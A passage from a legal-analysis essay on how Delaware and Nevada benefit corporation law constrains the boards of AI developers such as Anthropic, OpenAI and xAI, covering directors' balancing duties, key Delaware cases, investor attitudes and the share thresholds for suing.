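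The directors might instead remove the filters and give the model away only to embarrass a rival that sells security software to hospitals, expecting to lose money and gain nothing else. No person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve, so the decision would fail Delaware's test even if every director were informed and had no conflict. In Nevada, the plaintiff would argue that the directors did not act in good faith or with a view to the company's interests. But companies hardly ever release a product without a business reason, and the prospect of revenue is usually reason enough.

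A board could also breach its duty by agreeing that the public benefit is useful for recruiting staff but will play no part in its decisions. The directors would have given up one of the three interests altogether, and if the minutes recorded their agreement, a Delaware shareholder could sue over it. A competent lawyer would keep such a statement out of the minutes, but the directors might still hold that view.

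The side deal and the spiteful giveaway would also violate directors' duties in an ordinary company. In these examples, the benefit corporation statutes make a difference only where the board ignores the public benefit or openly renounces it.

### Is the duty nearly empty?

Critics draw a harsher conclusion, that the duty scarcely restrains anyone. Their argument combines several points, most of which are hard to dispute:

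1. The statutes do not fix how much the public benefit should weigh, so directors can give it very little.
2. Nearly every decision helps somebody. McDonnell noted in 2018 that managers can defend even a self-serving choice by pointing to some group that gains from it.
3. Courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest.
4. A large holding of the company's stock doesn't count as a conflict in Delaware.
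5. Becoming informed is cheap, since a short discussion and a list of the right topics will usually do.

If all of this is true, directors who care only about money can do almost everything they would do in an ordinary company, as long as they hold the meeting first. McDonnell has come to accept roughly this view, and in *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) calls adopting the form "cheap talk" and its duties too weak to create any real commitment. Fisch and Solomon, two law professors who studied listed PBCs, expect these companies to operate no differently from other listed companies unless their purposes become more definite and enforceable. That prediction will apply to Anthropic if it lists its shares.

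Chang (2024) calls the accountability mechanisms "toothless" but also complains that the vague duties increase directors' risk of liability. These two complaints are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a vague duty makes directors fear the cost of a lawsuit even if the plaintiff is likely to lose, but they have little to fear if nobody sues.

In *Director Primacy Is Taken to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, David Yosifon observes that directors already hold nearly all formal power in ordinary companies, and argues that the PBC's main effect is to give them more. They decide what the balance is, and few people can challenge it. As Dorff summarizes the argument, boards may use this freedom to take more risks, which could make their companies more inventive or lead them to neglect their social causes. This should worry people who want AI developers to be careful.

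Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, is the main defender of the benefit corporation in this debate. Dorff accepts most of the critics' description of the law but disputes their conclusions. Dorff calls the statutes "imperfect enforcement tools" but "excellent reinforcement tools", meaning that they can help a willing board serve the mission but can't force an unwilling one to.

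The duty helps partly through procedure. McDonnell, though skeptical overall, allowed in a 2018 article that it might force a board and its lawyers to list the affected interests and record evidence about each before any major decision. In the example, this would give the safety team a hearing that an ordinary board could have refused, and put its objection into the board's papers, where a shareholder might later find it. But McDonnell warned that such records could become "pro forma checklists". The records' value will depend largely on whether the safety team or the company's lawyers write the page about hospitals. The procedure is also most useful before the vote. Afterward, a thorough record mostly helps the directors, because it proves that they were informed.

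The duty may also change lawyers' advice to boards. Dorff points out that the supposed duty to maximize profit is nearly impossible to enforce, yet lawyers recite it to boards, and companies often act as if a court might hold them to it. An unenforceable duty to the public might shape a company's culture in the same way.

This is the best argument for the duty, but the comparison is uneven. Joo attributes companies' pursuit of profit to other pressures, such as executives' stock-based pay and the fear of a takeover, and none of these pushes a board toward its public benefit. Dorff replies that boards tie pay to the share price because they believe the law requires them to serve shareholders, so the pay results partly from the law. If that were right, PBC boards should have started tying pay to their missions, but they apparently haven't. Summer Kim, another contributor to the symposium on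 Dorff's book, cited a study that found benefit corporations were not yet using such pay.

Directors who sincerely want to follow the law may not need the threat of a lawsuit. The duty is probably most useful on a divided board. A director who wants the three-month delay can tell the others that the law requires them to weigh the danger to hospitals, and they can't reply that their only duty is to the shareholders. Dorff also cites Patrick Corrigan's finding that listed PBCs disclosed more than comparable companies about several workforce matters, including board oversight of those matters. This is consistent with directors being sincere, but companies that choose the form may already have been more open, and they could disclose more without behaving better.

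McDonnell wrote that directors of benefit corporations are likely to believe strongly that they are doing good, and that vague standards won't give them much of a reality check. This concern applies with some force to AI developers, because a director who thinks humanity is safest if the company stays ahead can balance the interests in good faith and still decide every time to release the model.

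Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, argued in *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"* (2014) that benefit corporation statutes could change the accountability structure in which managers work. According to Posner's summary, Strine thought it naive to believe that directors of ordinary companies may already serve other groups, and largely ineffective to urge them to do so. On this view, a statutory duty is better than an appeal to conscience. But the duty may still be weak, because accountability depends on who can remove directors or sue them, and Delaware's balancing duty leaves both powers with shareholders.

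Another option is to replace the balancing requirement with a rule that a court can check. In *A Tall Order* (2026), Dana Brakman Reiser calls for legal forms that people have better reason to trust. She cites Britain's community interest company, which caps dividends, and Romanian social enterprises, which must devote a fixed share of profits to their social purposes. A judge can enforce a cap without deciding how much a public benefit is worth. Brakman Reiser accepts that such rules may keep these companies from raising enough capital to grow. This would be a bigger problem for an AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing than for most companies.

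Companies could also set the missing weights for profit and mission themselves. In *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* (2024), Dorff suggests minimum thresholds for both, or a fixed ratio between them, such as the share of low-income homes in an apartment building. An AI developer might commit a tenth of its computing power to safety research. McDonnell finds these ideas useful but worries that people will work toward whatever the company measures and neglect the rest. For example, the AI developer could meet its quota with research that doesn't make any model safer.

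Dorff thinks it is too early to make the statutes stricter, because tough rules could leave only a handful of companies using the form and expose them to many meritless lawsuits. McDonnell replies that stricter rules would mainly drive away companies that shouldn't be using the form. McDonnell had been closer to Dorff in *Committing To Doing Good and Doing Well* (2014), which judged that the statutes "got it just right", with enough risk of liability to make managers pay attention and to let courts shape norms of good behavior. That view relied on judges to define the duty case by case. By 2018 there were still no cases, and McDonnell suspected there might never be any, since plaintiffs with little chance of winning seldom sue.

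McDonnell now thinks the search for a more precise duty is probably hopeless, and would rather change who makes the decisions, for instance by letting employees and other affected groups elect some of the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed who picks their directors, but Anthropic gave that power to trustees and OpenAI gave it to a nonprofit foundation.

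## What the status lets directors do for the mission

Some directors of an AI developer will want to give up profit for the mission, whether trustees, a foundation or ordinary shareholders elected them. They need to be confident that a shareholder who objects can't sue them and win, but they don't need a law that compels them to act. Benefit corporation status gives them that confidence, which is probably the most dependable thing it does.

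The board of a Delaware PBC can decide that a product is too dangerous to sell, write in its minutes that the decision will cost shareholders money, and still pass the lenient test in section 365(b). But PBC status adds protection only in lawsuits that the board of an ordinary company would have lost, and ordinary boards seldom lose them.

### What an ordinary board can already do

Suppose an AI developer's new model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network, and the board votes for the three-month delay that the safety team wants. If the developer were an ordinary Delaware company, a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly fail. The directors could say that an attack on a hospital would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and invite regulation. Under the business judgment rule, no judge would check whether they had calculated the financial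 effects correctly.

A dispute over retirees' shares illustrates how much discretion the rule leaves directors. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company was about to sell one of its two businesses in a deal worth about $700 a share. Before the deal closed, it used a contractual right to buy back retired employees' shares at $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the other stockholders. Two retired executives sued, and Delaware's Supreme Court rejected their claims. The judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* later thought the directors could also lawfully have let the retirees keep their shares, if only they believed that current employees would notice, work harder and stay longer.

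An ordinary board may be generous if it believes shareholders will eventually benefit. Its legal position is weak if it admits that it doesn't care whether they do. Judges also examine its reasons more closely when it is fighting off an unwelcome investor or selling the company.

### Craigslist's poison pill

Craigslist's directors fought off an investor and made that admission in the same case. Chandler (2010), the judge in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, described a company of about 34 employees that ran nearly all its advertisements for free, charging only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. In 2004 eBay bought the other 28.4% and paid the two men $8 million each as part of the deal.

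Three years later eBay launched a rival site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake, and when it refused, they used their control of the board against it. They adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which restricted eBay from buying more shares and made it hard for eBay to sell its stake as a single block. They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave Craigslist first refusal on its existing ones. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%. They also staggered the board's elections so eBay could no longer elect a director by itself.

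Delaware courts review a poison pill under the stricter test of *Unocal* (1985). The directors must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion. Newmark and Buckmaster said they feared that after their deaths eBay would buy shares from their heirs and turn a public service into a moneymaking site. Chandler replied that the "Inc." after a company's name must at least mean that directors promote its value for the stockholders, so a policy that openly rejected that aim could not justify the pill. He canceled the pill and the share offer but left the staggered elections in place.

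The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests, since eBay had challenged only the three defensive measures and the opinion did not require Craigslist to start charging for advertisements. Chandler wrote that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, there would have been no one to object. He also accepted that a board can give to charity, raise wages or promote a particular culture if it rationally judges that shareholders will eventually gain.

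PBC status would have removed one of Chandler's objections. Craigslist could have named free community advertising as its public benefit, and its directors could have defended that benefit without pretending that it made money. But Chandler found that the two men had acted to punish eBay for competing with them, and the status doesn't help directors who use the mission as a pretext. He also found that the pill did nothing for the company's culture, which they could preserve anyway as long as they held a majority. A PBC's board would probably have lost on those findings too.

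### Selling to the highest bidder

An ordinary board has the least freedom when it sells the company for cash. The leading case is *Revlon* (1986), which *McRitchie* recounts. Pantry Pride made a hostile offer of $47.50 a share for Revlon, the cosmetics company, and later raised its bid to $56.25. Revlon's board preferred Forstmann Little, a private equity firm that offered $57.25 on terms designed to keep other bidders away. Forstmann had also promised to support the falling price of notes that Revlon had recently given its shareholders in exchange for some of their stock.

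Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the board. Once Revlon was for sale, the directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders" and could not favor the noteholders. The board of a company that stays in business can say that helping its lenders benefits shareholders by making later borrowing easier. That argument fails in a cash sale because the departing shareholders won't benefit from later borrowing.

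Suppose an AI developer is for sale. One bidder offers $60 billion and plans to close the safety team, while another offers $55 billion and would keep it. An ordinary Delaware board would have to take the $60 billion, unless it doubted that the bidder could pay. A PBC's board could probably take the $55 billion, since the shareholders' financial return is only one of the interests it must balance, though no court has yet confirmed this.

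Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis told Ortutay, refusing Musk's offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. Gadinis says a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation.

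Gadinis simplifies the law a little. The *Revlon* duty applies once a company is up for sale. A board that hasn't decided to sell can resist a bid, but it needs a reason that a court will accept. The usual reason is that the price is too low, but according to Gadinis, the directors' own advisers had ruled that out.

If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have turned Musk down and given their real reason, and the status would have given them a defense in court. But they might not have kept their seats for long. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) stress in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* that a PBC's shareholders elect its board just as other shareholders do. Shareholders who wanted Musk's money could have voted in directors who would accept his offer.

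### Whether directors need the protection

Critics such as Blount and Offei-Danso (2013) call the form a questionable solution to a "non-existent problem" in the subtitle of *The Benefit Corporation*. They also think it could do harm, because managers who must pursue several aims at once become less likely to achieve any of them.

Joo made the legal part of this argument, which concerns the business judgment rule, and it also appears in a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024). An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Mark Underberg, a retired corporate lawyer who knew of no case in which a court had held directors liable for a routine business decision because they considered anyone besides shareholders. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) adds practical evidence, quoting Peter Molk's observation that many companies now using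 the new forms had operated for years as ordinary corporations.

The critics' argument is even stronger in Nevada, where the constituency statute would have let xAI's directors delay a dangerous model for the public's sake even without benefit corporation status. The status therefore gave them very little added protection.

The argument is harder to sustain in Delaware. Underberg's claim covers routine decisions, not the sale of a company or the defense against a takeover. Strine thought it naive to believe that ordinary directors may already serve other groups, and in 2012 he urged people to accept that for-profit companies will seek profit for their stockholders "using all legal means available". According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Public Benefit Corporations?* (2016), an ordinary Delaware company may help its employees or the poor, but the main aim must be to improve returns for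 its shareholders.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* has since made this view hard to dispute. James McRitchie, a shareholder of Meta, sued its directors for running the company in ways that raised its profits and harmed everyone else. The complaint cited press reports on Meta's internal research, including a finding that heavier use of Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. McRitchie argued that most shareholders own a bit of every large company, so harm to the whole economy harms them too. The directors did not deny that they ran Meta to benefit its shareholders as shareholders of Meta, and said Delaware law required them to.

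The judge agreed and dismissed the case in April 2024. An ordinary board must try to increase the value of its own company for the stockholders. It can look after employees, customers or lenders to do that, but it owes them no separate duty. The opinion sets one firm limit: directors may not knowingly break the law to make money. Otherwise, the judge thought company law was the wrong tool for preventing harm to outsiders.

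The opinion also distinguishes a "standard of conduct", which describes what directors ought to do, from a "standard of review", which is the test a court applies when someone sues them. This distinction largely reconciles Strine with his critics. The critics are right that a court will hardly ever catch an ordinary corporation's board that quietly puts the public first, but Strine is right that the board is still doing something it shouldn't. The standard of conduct may matter to an AI developer's directors even if no one sues. Without benefit corporation status, their lawyers will tell them to find a commercial reason for every safety measure, and a measure with no plausible commercial reason may never reach a vote.

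However, *McRitchie* also weakens the case for the status, because the judge thought an ordinary company could get much the same permission through its charter, by narrowing the company's purpose, limiting the board's powers or redirecting the directors' duties. The judge cited the PBC statute's balancing language as an example of what Delaware allows, and suggested that a comparable clause would be valid in an ordinary company. A founder who wants only the protection could therefore do without the status. The advantage of the status is that the legislature has already approved its wording, whereas a company might have to defend its own clause in court.

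Some critics had feared that if the law offered benefit corporations as a special form for serving the public, judges might conclude that ordinary companies must serve only their shareholders. The Grunin Center's 2025 report says *McRitchie* confirms this fear. That goes too far, since the judge drew the rule mainly from older cases such as *Unocal* and *Revlon*, which Delaware's Supreme Court decided more than 25 years before the state had a PBC statute.

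### The same freedom to choose profit

Section 365 protects the board equally whether it accepts $55 billion to save the safety team or $60 billion and lets the team go. A director may vote for the higher bid because she believes that bidder will build better hospital software, or simply that shareholders have waited long enough for their money. She has then balanced the three interests as well as a director who votes for the lower bid.

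Dorff answers that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. That is probably true, but most of those boards would have considered those costs anyway. Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, similarly argues that the statutes at best help companies that already wish to behave responsibly.

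A dispute with the Department of War in early 2026 put two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, in nearly the same position. According to the Grunin Center's 2026 report, the department presented both with a contract that gave it significant discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted firmer protection against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed with an added restriction and maintains that its contract has stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic had been negotiating.

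Each company could easily reconcile its choice with its mission. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI "responsibly", and refusing to help with mass surveillance is easy to defend as responsible. OpenAI said that a good future requires deep collaboration between AI developers and the government. The Grunin Center finds support for this in the OpenAI Charter's language on broadly distributed benefits and cooperation. The mission in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation allows such collaboration at least as easily.

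The Grunin Center infers from this that the benefit corporation form "did not function as a governance constraint" in this case. The inference is reasonable, but the case is a weak test. The two companies weren't deciding on the same contract, since OpenAI got a term added, and an ordinary company could probably have made either choice. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal, the rate at which iPhone users deleted ChatGPT rose by 295%, and Claude became the most downloaded AI app. An ordinary board that had refused the contract could have said it was protecting its customers' trust and cited these figures as evidence, so Anthropic may not have needed the legal protection.

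The Grunin Center concedes that the comparison doesn't rule out some other action that an ordinary company could take and a benefit corporation could not. The evidence of a constraint would be better if a board had wanted to sign but held back because its lawyers warned that the balancing duty prevented it. The report describes no such case at either company.

### What investors make of the form

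Investors have funded PBCs even though the board of a PBC can lawfully choose to earn them less. Dorff and colleagues studied all 295 Delaware PBCs that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. These companies raised more than $2.5 billion, an average of roughly $8.5 million each. The investors included conventional venture capital firms, which have to earn a profit for their own clients. They invested at about the same stages as in ordinary startups, though in slightly smaller amounts.

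PBCs that sell to consumers raised more on average than other PBCs. This fits the suspicion that companies use the status as advertising, although Dorff and colleagues also consider other explanations. They conclude that investors tolerate the status but rarely invest because of it. The lack of court decisions on directors' duties is a drawback, but it has not kept investors away.

The sample includes only companies that found investors, so it can't show how many founders failed to raise money as PBCs or dropped the idea because an investor objected. The companies were also small. Dorff and colleagues expected PBCs to remain mostly small, new firms in the medium term, but within five years Anthropic and OpenAI were very large exceptions.

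There is less evidence about companies listed on the stock market. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon counted only three listed PBCs in October 2020: Laureate Education, Lemonade and Vital Farms. Shares in Lemonade, an insurer, had risen 139% on their first day of trading. The status evidently didn't deter buyers, though one company's first day is weak evidence. By November 2026 the listed PBCs also included Warby Parker and Veeva Systems, but according to Ortutay all of them were much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

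Ortutay also reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives the board more power than it gives them. The complaint is fair in court, where shareholders can no longer rely on the argument that directors should have put their returns first, but they lose very little outside it. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon note that shareholders can still vote directors out or sell their shares and push the price down, and conclude that a PBC's commitment is only as strong as its shareholders' willingness to support it. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, an empirical study, likewise finds that the statutes' default rules undermine the form's value as a commitment.

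Fisch and Davidoff Solomon give the example of Etsy, an online marketplace that went public while it was certified by B Lab and planned to become a PBC. When Etsy missed its earnings targets, activist shareholders forced it to give up both the certification and the plan. Etsy never had a PBC's legal protection, but it would have been of limited use because it applies to lawsuits, and the activists didn't need to sue.

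OpenAI's explanation of its restructuring is perhaps the best evidence of what large investors think. Its earlier structure capped their returns. In December 2024 OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed to become a PBC, which would remove the cap and leave the board with a duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. Investors who had been unwilling to accept the cap were apparently content with that duty, so they presumably expected it to reduce their returns much less.

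## Who may sue, and why the public may not

In Delaware, only the investors who accept the balancing duty may sue over it, and most of them own too little stock to do so. Section 367 of the Delaware Code requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company has shares listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or stock worth $2 million, whichever is less. Shareholders can combine their holdings to meet this ownership threshold.

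The threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty. An investor with a single share can still bring an ordinary claim against a PBC's directors, for instance that they approved a data center contract because they owned the data center.

The difference between a suit to enforce the certificate of incorporation and a suit to enforce the balancing duty could matter at OpenAI, whose certificate requires the board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A small shareholder could argue that a suit over that clause enforces the certificate, so section 367 doesn't apply. OpenAI would reply that the clause only adjusts the balancing duty, so section 367 does apply.

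### The 2020 change and the other hurdles

Until 2020, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) allowed stockholders with 2% to "maintain a derivative lawsuit" over the balancing duty. It didn't mention direct suits, which stockholders bring in their own name over their own loss. A stockholder with 100 shares could have argued that a direct suit needed no minimum stake, because the legislature had restricted only derivative ones. The company could have answered that the legislature meant to allow no other kind. The 2020 amendment settled this in the companies' favor by extending section 367's threshold to every "individual, derivative or any other type of action".

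A plaintiff who meets the threshold must still satisfy the usual conditions for a derivative suit. Section 327 of the General Corporation Law requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision, or to have acquired it later by inheritance or in a similar way. Investors who first bought Anthropic shares when it listed in November 2026 can't bring a derivative suit over a model it released that October. But section 327 doesn't set a minimum holding, so someone who owned ten shares when the board approved a release could apparently buy enough to reach the $2 million threshold before filing.

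According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, the shareholder must also either ask the directors to act or explain in the complaint why asking would be futile because the directors couldn't judge the request independently. A board that has just voted to release a model is unlikely to agree to sue its own members. But to skip the request, the shareholder usually has to show that at least half the directors have a personal stake or face a serious risk of liability. That is hard at a PBC, because owning its stock doesn't by itself give directors a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, and they seldom risk paying damages for those decisions.

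Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo also discuss a possible way around the threshold. If an ordinary company owns a PBC, one of the parent's shareholders might bring a "double derivative" suit to enforce a claim that belongs to the subsidiary. They doubt this would be workable under existing case law. The current wording of section 367 seems to be a further obstacle, because it requires plaintiffs in any action to own shares in the PBC, and the parent's shareholders may own none.

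### Nevada's list of plaintiffs

The Nevada Revised Statutes allow claims over the public benefit only in a benefit enforcement proceeding, and list who may bring one:

- the company itself;
- a shareholder who owned at least 2% of a class or series of shares when the disputed act or omission took place;
- any director;
- a person or group that owned at least 5% of a parent company at that time;
- anyone else whom the company's articles or bylaws authorize.

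A parent here means an owner of at least half the benefit corporation. Everyone on the list except the company sues derivatively.

The director's right is probably the most useful. If the board voted six to one to release the model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, the director who wanted a three-month delay could sue without owning a share. That director would already have read the testers' findings and heard what the other directors said, while an outside shareholder would have to demand records to learn the same facts.

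Delaware gives a dissenting director no such right. Read literally, section 367 even stops a PBC from suing its former directors over the balancing requirement, because a company doesn't own any of its outstanding shares.

Nevada's wording also has a weakness. A proceeding may be "commenced or maintained" only by the people on the list, so a suit brought by the dissenting director may lose its plaintiff if the shareholders remove that director from the board.

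| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder's minimum stake | 2% of outstanding shares, or $2 million of stock in a listed company if that is less | 2% of any class or series, listed or not |
| Date that counts | The day of filing | The time of the act or omission |
| Pooling of small stakes | Allowed | Unclear for shareholders, allowed for a parent's owners |
| Director without shares | May not sue | May sue |
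| Owners of a parent company | No provision | May sue with 5% |
| Extra plaintiffs named by the company | No provision | Allowed |

It is unclear whether Nevada shareholders may pool their holdings to qualify to sue, because the statute's list of who may sue refers to "a shareholder" in the singular. Courts often read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural. But the same list refers to "a person or group of persons" for a parent's owners, which suggests that the legislature would have used similar words for shareholders if it had meant to let them pool.

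The two states also measure the stake at different dates. Under Delaware law, campaigners can assemble the necessary stake after a bad decision, as long as they held some stock beforehand, whereas Nevada law requires them to have held the full 2% at the time of the decision.

A Nevada company can add people to the list of those who may sue but can't remove anyone, because its articles and bylaws may not limit or override the benefit corporation chapter.

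### The stake needed at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

To sue, shareholders of a listed Delaware company need 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The two limits are equal when the company is worth $100 million. Above that value, the limit stays at $2 million however large the company becomes. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so listing cuts the necessary stake ten-thousandfold.

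Anthropic has been through almost exactly this change. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion a few months later, according to Fortune (2026). A 2% stake was therefore worth about $7.6 billion and then $19.3 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. They closed that day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, a plaintiff needed 20,583 shares.

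The minimum stake is roughly one Anthropic share in 650,000. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares outstanding. Without the dollar limit, plaintiffs would have needed 266 million shares, worth about $26 billion.

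Two percent of the $1.75 trillion market value reported in the press is $35 billion. That figure is too high because section 367 counts only outstanding shares, while the valuation at the offer price included employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). The figures for the months before the listing are probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

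The offering covered 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), enough for more than 54,000 stakes of the minimum size needed to sue. Small investors could also pool their holdings to reach that minimum. Two thousand people with about $1,000 of stock each, or some ten shares, would together hold enough.

OpenAI is still unlisted. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed the plan, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, plaintiffs must together own 2% of its stock, or $2 billion of stock for every $100 billion that the company is worth. Its controlling foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than that, but most employees would need many colleagues to join them. The foundation has little reason to sue, since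 it appoints the directors and can replace them.

xAI in early 2024 was an unlisted Nevada company. If it had issued only one class of shares, a shareholder would have needed $20 million of stock for every billion dollars of the company's value. But startups usually issue a new series of shares in each funding round, and Nevada measures the 2% against a single class or series. If xAI had sold a series worth $500 million, an investor with $10 million of it could have sued, whatever the rest of the company was worth. Listing would not have lowered the stake, because Nevada has no dollar limit. Any xAI director could also have sued without owning stock, though directors whom a founder has chosen seldom take the founder's company to court.

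### Which shares count

Section 367 doesn't explain how to count shares when a company has several classes, and Anthropic has an unusual number of them. The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of common stock:

- Class A carries one vote a share and is the only class on the stock exchange;
- Class N carries no votes except where the law requires them, and belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google;
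- Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors;
- Class F is a single share that gives a company formed by the founders 50.1% of the general vote;
- Class E gives employees a vote on a few matters.

Classes T, F and E carry no economic rights.

Amazon and Google can probably sue even though they can't vote, because section 367 bases the right to sue on share ownership. Their Class N shares aren't listed, but the dollar limit applies to any company with listed shares, whichever class the plaintiff holds. The market value of Class N stock is also fairly easy to establish, since the stock generally converts to Class A when its holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer.

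The Trust is in a worse position to sue because its shares have no economic rights and so can hardly have a market value of $2 million. Anthropic created the Trust to protect the company's mission, but the Trust can't sue over the balancing duty unless it holds 2% of all the shares by number. It can instead remove directors, which is quicker than a lawsuit.

Counting shares by number can also produce odd results in an unlisted company. Investors in Anthropic's last private funding round paid about $589 per preferred share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). After a stock split in September, each of these shares could convert into ten common shares. If a judge had counted every share as one, those investors would have needed ten times as much money in the company as common stockholders to reach 2%. The judge could have avoided this by counting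 the preferred shares as if they had already converted, but section 367 doesn't specify which method to use.

### Why the people affected have no claim

The board must balance the interests of parties like the hospitals in the example, but those parties can't sue over the balance. Under section 365(b), the public benefit provisions don't give directors a duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Nevada law likewise gives directors and officers no duty to people merely because they are beneficiaries of the public benefit. Everyone is a beneficiary of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to benefit humanity, but that doesn't give anyone the right to sue.

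Neither statute gives the attorney general a role in enforcing the benefit. State attorneys general have some power over OpenAI through its nonprofit, but that power doesn't come from PBC status.

Despite these exclusions, an outsider such as a hospital could still sue over a broken contract, or argue that the developer's negligence caused its losses. If its endowment held $2 million of Anthropic stock, it could also sue as a shareholder over the balancing duty. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to Anthropic, but the hospital might care more about stopping the release. Since the listing, wealthy outsiders have therefore been able to qualify to sue by buying $2 million of stock, provided they buy it before the decision they want to challenge.

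A Nevada company can, at no cost, give outsiders the right to enforce its stated public benefit. Its articles could authorize a hospital association or a nonprofit that studies AI safety to bring benefit enforcement proceedings. The rule that directors owe beneficiaries no duty wouldn't prevent this, because such a plaintiff sues on the company's behalf. Delaware's section 367 has no equivalent provision. No public account suggests that xAI has authorized any outsider to sue.

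### Are the limits justified?

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo write that the 2% rule is meant to ensure that only stockholders with "an appreciable ownership" can sue over the public benefit. Such rules are usually meant to prevent nuisance suits, weak cases that a company settles because fighting them would cost more. AI developers have good reason to worry about these suits, because each new model affects millions of people and almost any release will harm somebody. If everyone affected could sue, a competitor or a determined critic could take every release to court.

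A breach of the balancing duty is also easy to allege, which is a fair argument for a stricter filter than ordinary companies have.

But the size of a shareholding is a poor guide to the merit of a lawsuit, and Delaware's two limits are hard to reconcile. If $2 million of stock shows that a plaintiff is serious when a company is worth over $1 trillion, then an investor with $10 billion in the same company a month earlier, before it listed, was serious too. The percentage rule works better for small companies. It is reasonable to require a plaintiff to own $20,000 of a bakery worth $1 million. Delaware wrote the rule in 2013, when the typical PBC was a small private business, and the legislature probably didn't imagine an unlisted one worth $965 billion.

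Delaware also has other ways to stop weak cases. Plaintiffs must have owned stock at the time of the decision they are challenging, and they must first ask the board to act or justify not asking. Section 365(b)'s test is also lenient to directors, so a judge can dismiss many claims early. Ordinary Delaware companies manage without an ownership threshold. James McRitchie didn't need 2% of Meta to sue its directors, and the judge dismissed the case without a trial.

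But the threshold also keeps out shareholders who want less of the public benefit. One of Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's examples of a possible claim is that the directors have stopped pursuing a return for stockholders. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for three months, a hedge fund with $2 million of stock could sue over the delay. It would probably lose, but the case would cost the company money and take up its executives' time. Investors who want higher returns are likely to outnumber those who want more caution, so a low threshold isn't obviously good for the public.

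The limits may also help companies recruit directors, since people might refuse to serve if anyone could sue them. But this is a weak reason to stop small shareholders from suing, because ordinary listed companies find directors even though an investor with one share can sue them, and companies normally pay directors' legal costs.

A better argument against letting the public sue is that members of the public have conflicting interests. A hospital might want a risky AI model held back, while a patient might want it released at once because it also helps doctors choose treatments. If the directors owed both of them an enforceable duty, someone could sue whichever way the board voted. Directors might then choose whatever is easiest to defend in court, which may not be safest for the public.

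However, the danger of conflicting claims from millions of people doesn't justify barring one carefully chosen body from suing. A single hospital association or safety organization can't overwhelm the courts with claims, and it would have to answer to its members or funders for the cases it brought. Nevada's provision for extra plaintiffs already allows such a body to be given the right to sue.

### Who would want to sue

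A shareholder with enough stock to sue may not want to do so for the public's sake. Suppose a successful lawsuit delays the model and reduces Anthropic's value by $1 billion. Amazon would lose about $146 million. Each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, or 1.8% of those outstanding, and would lose about $18 million. A plaintiff with the minimum $2 million in stock would lose about $1,550.

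Before the listing, therefore, the only people who met the threshold for bringing these suits were those who stood to lose most by winning them. Since the listing, people with almost nothing to lose from a delay can also sue, but they can expect almost no financial gain and have to pay for the case. Lawyers in shareholder suits usually work for a share of what they win, so they have little reason to take a claim that seldom leads to damages. A Nevada court may order reimbursement of a successful plaintiff's expenses if the breach was without justification, but the plaintiff has to finance the case until then.

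Amazon and Google could afford any lawsuit, but they have conflicting interests. They sell Claude through their cloud services and keep a fee. Sales through such marketplaces, including Microsoft's, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. A delay would cost them some of those fees, but it would also help the competing models they sell.

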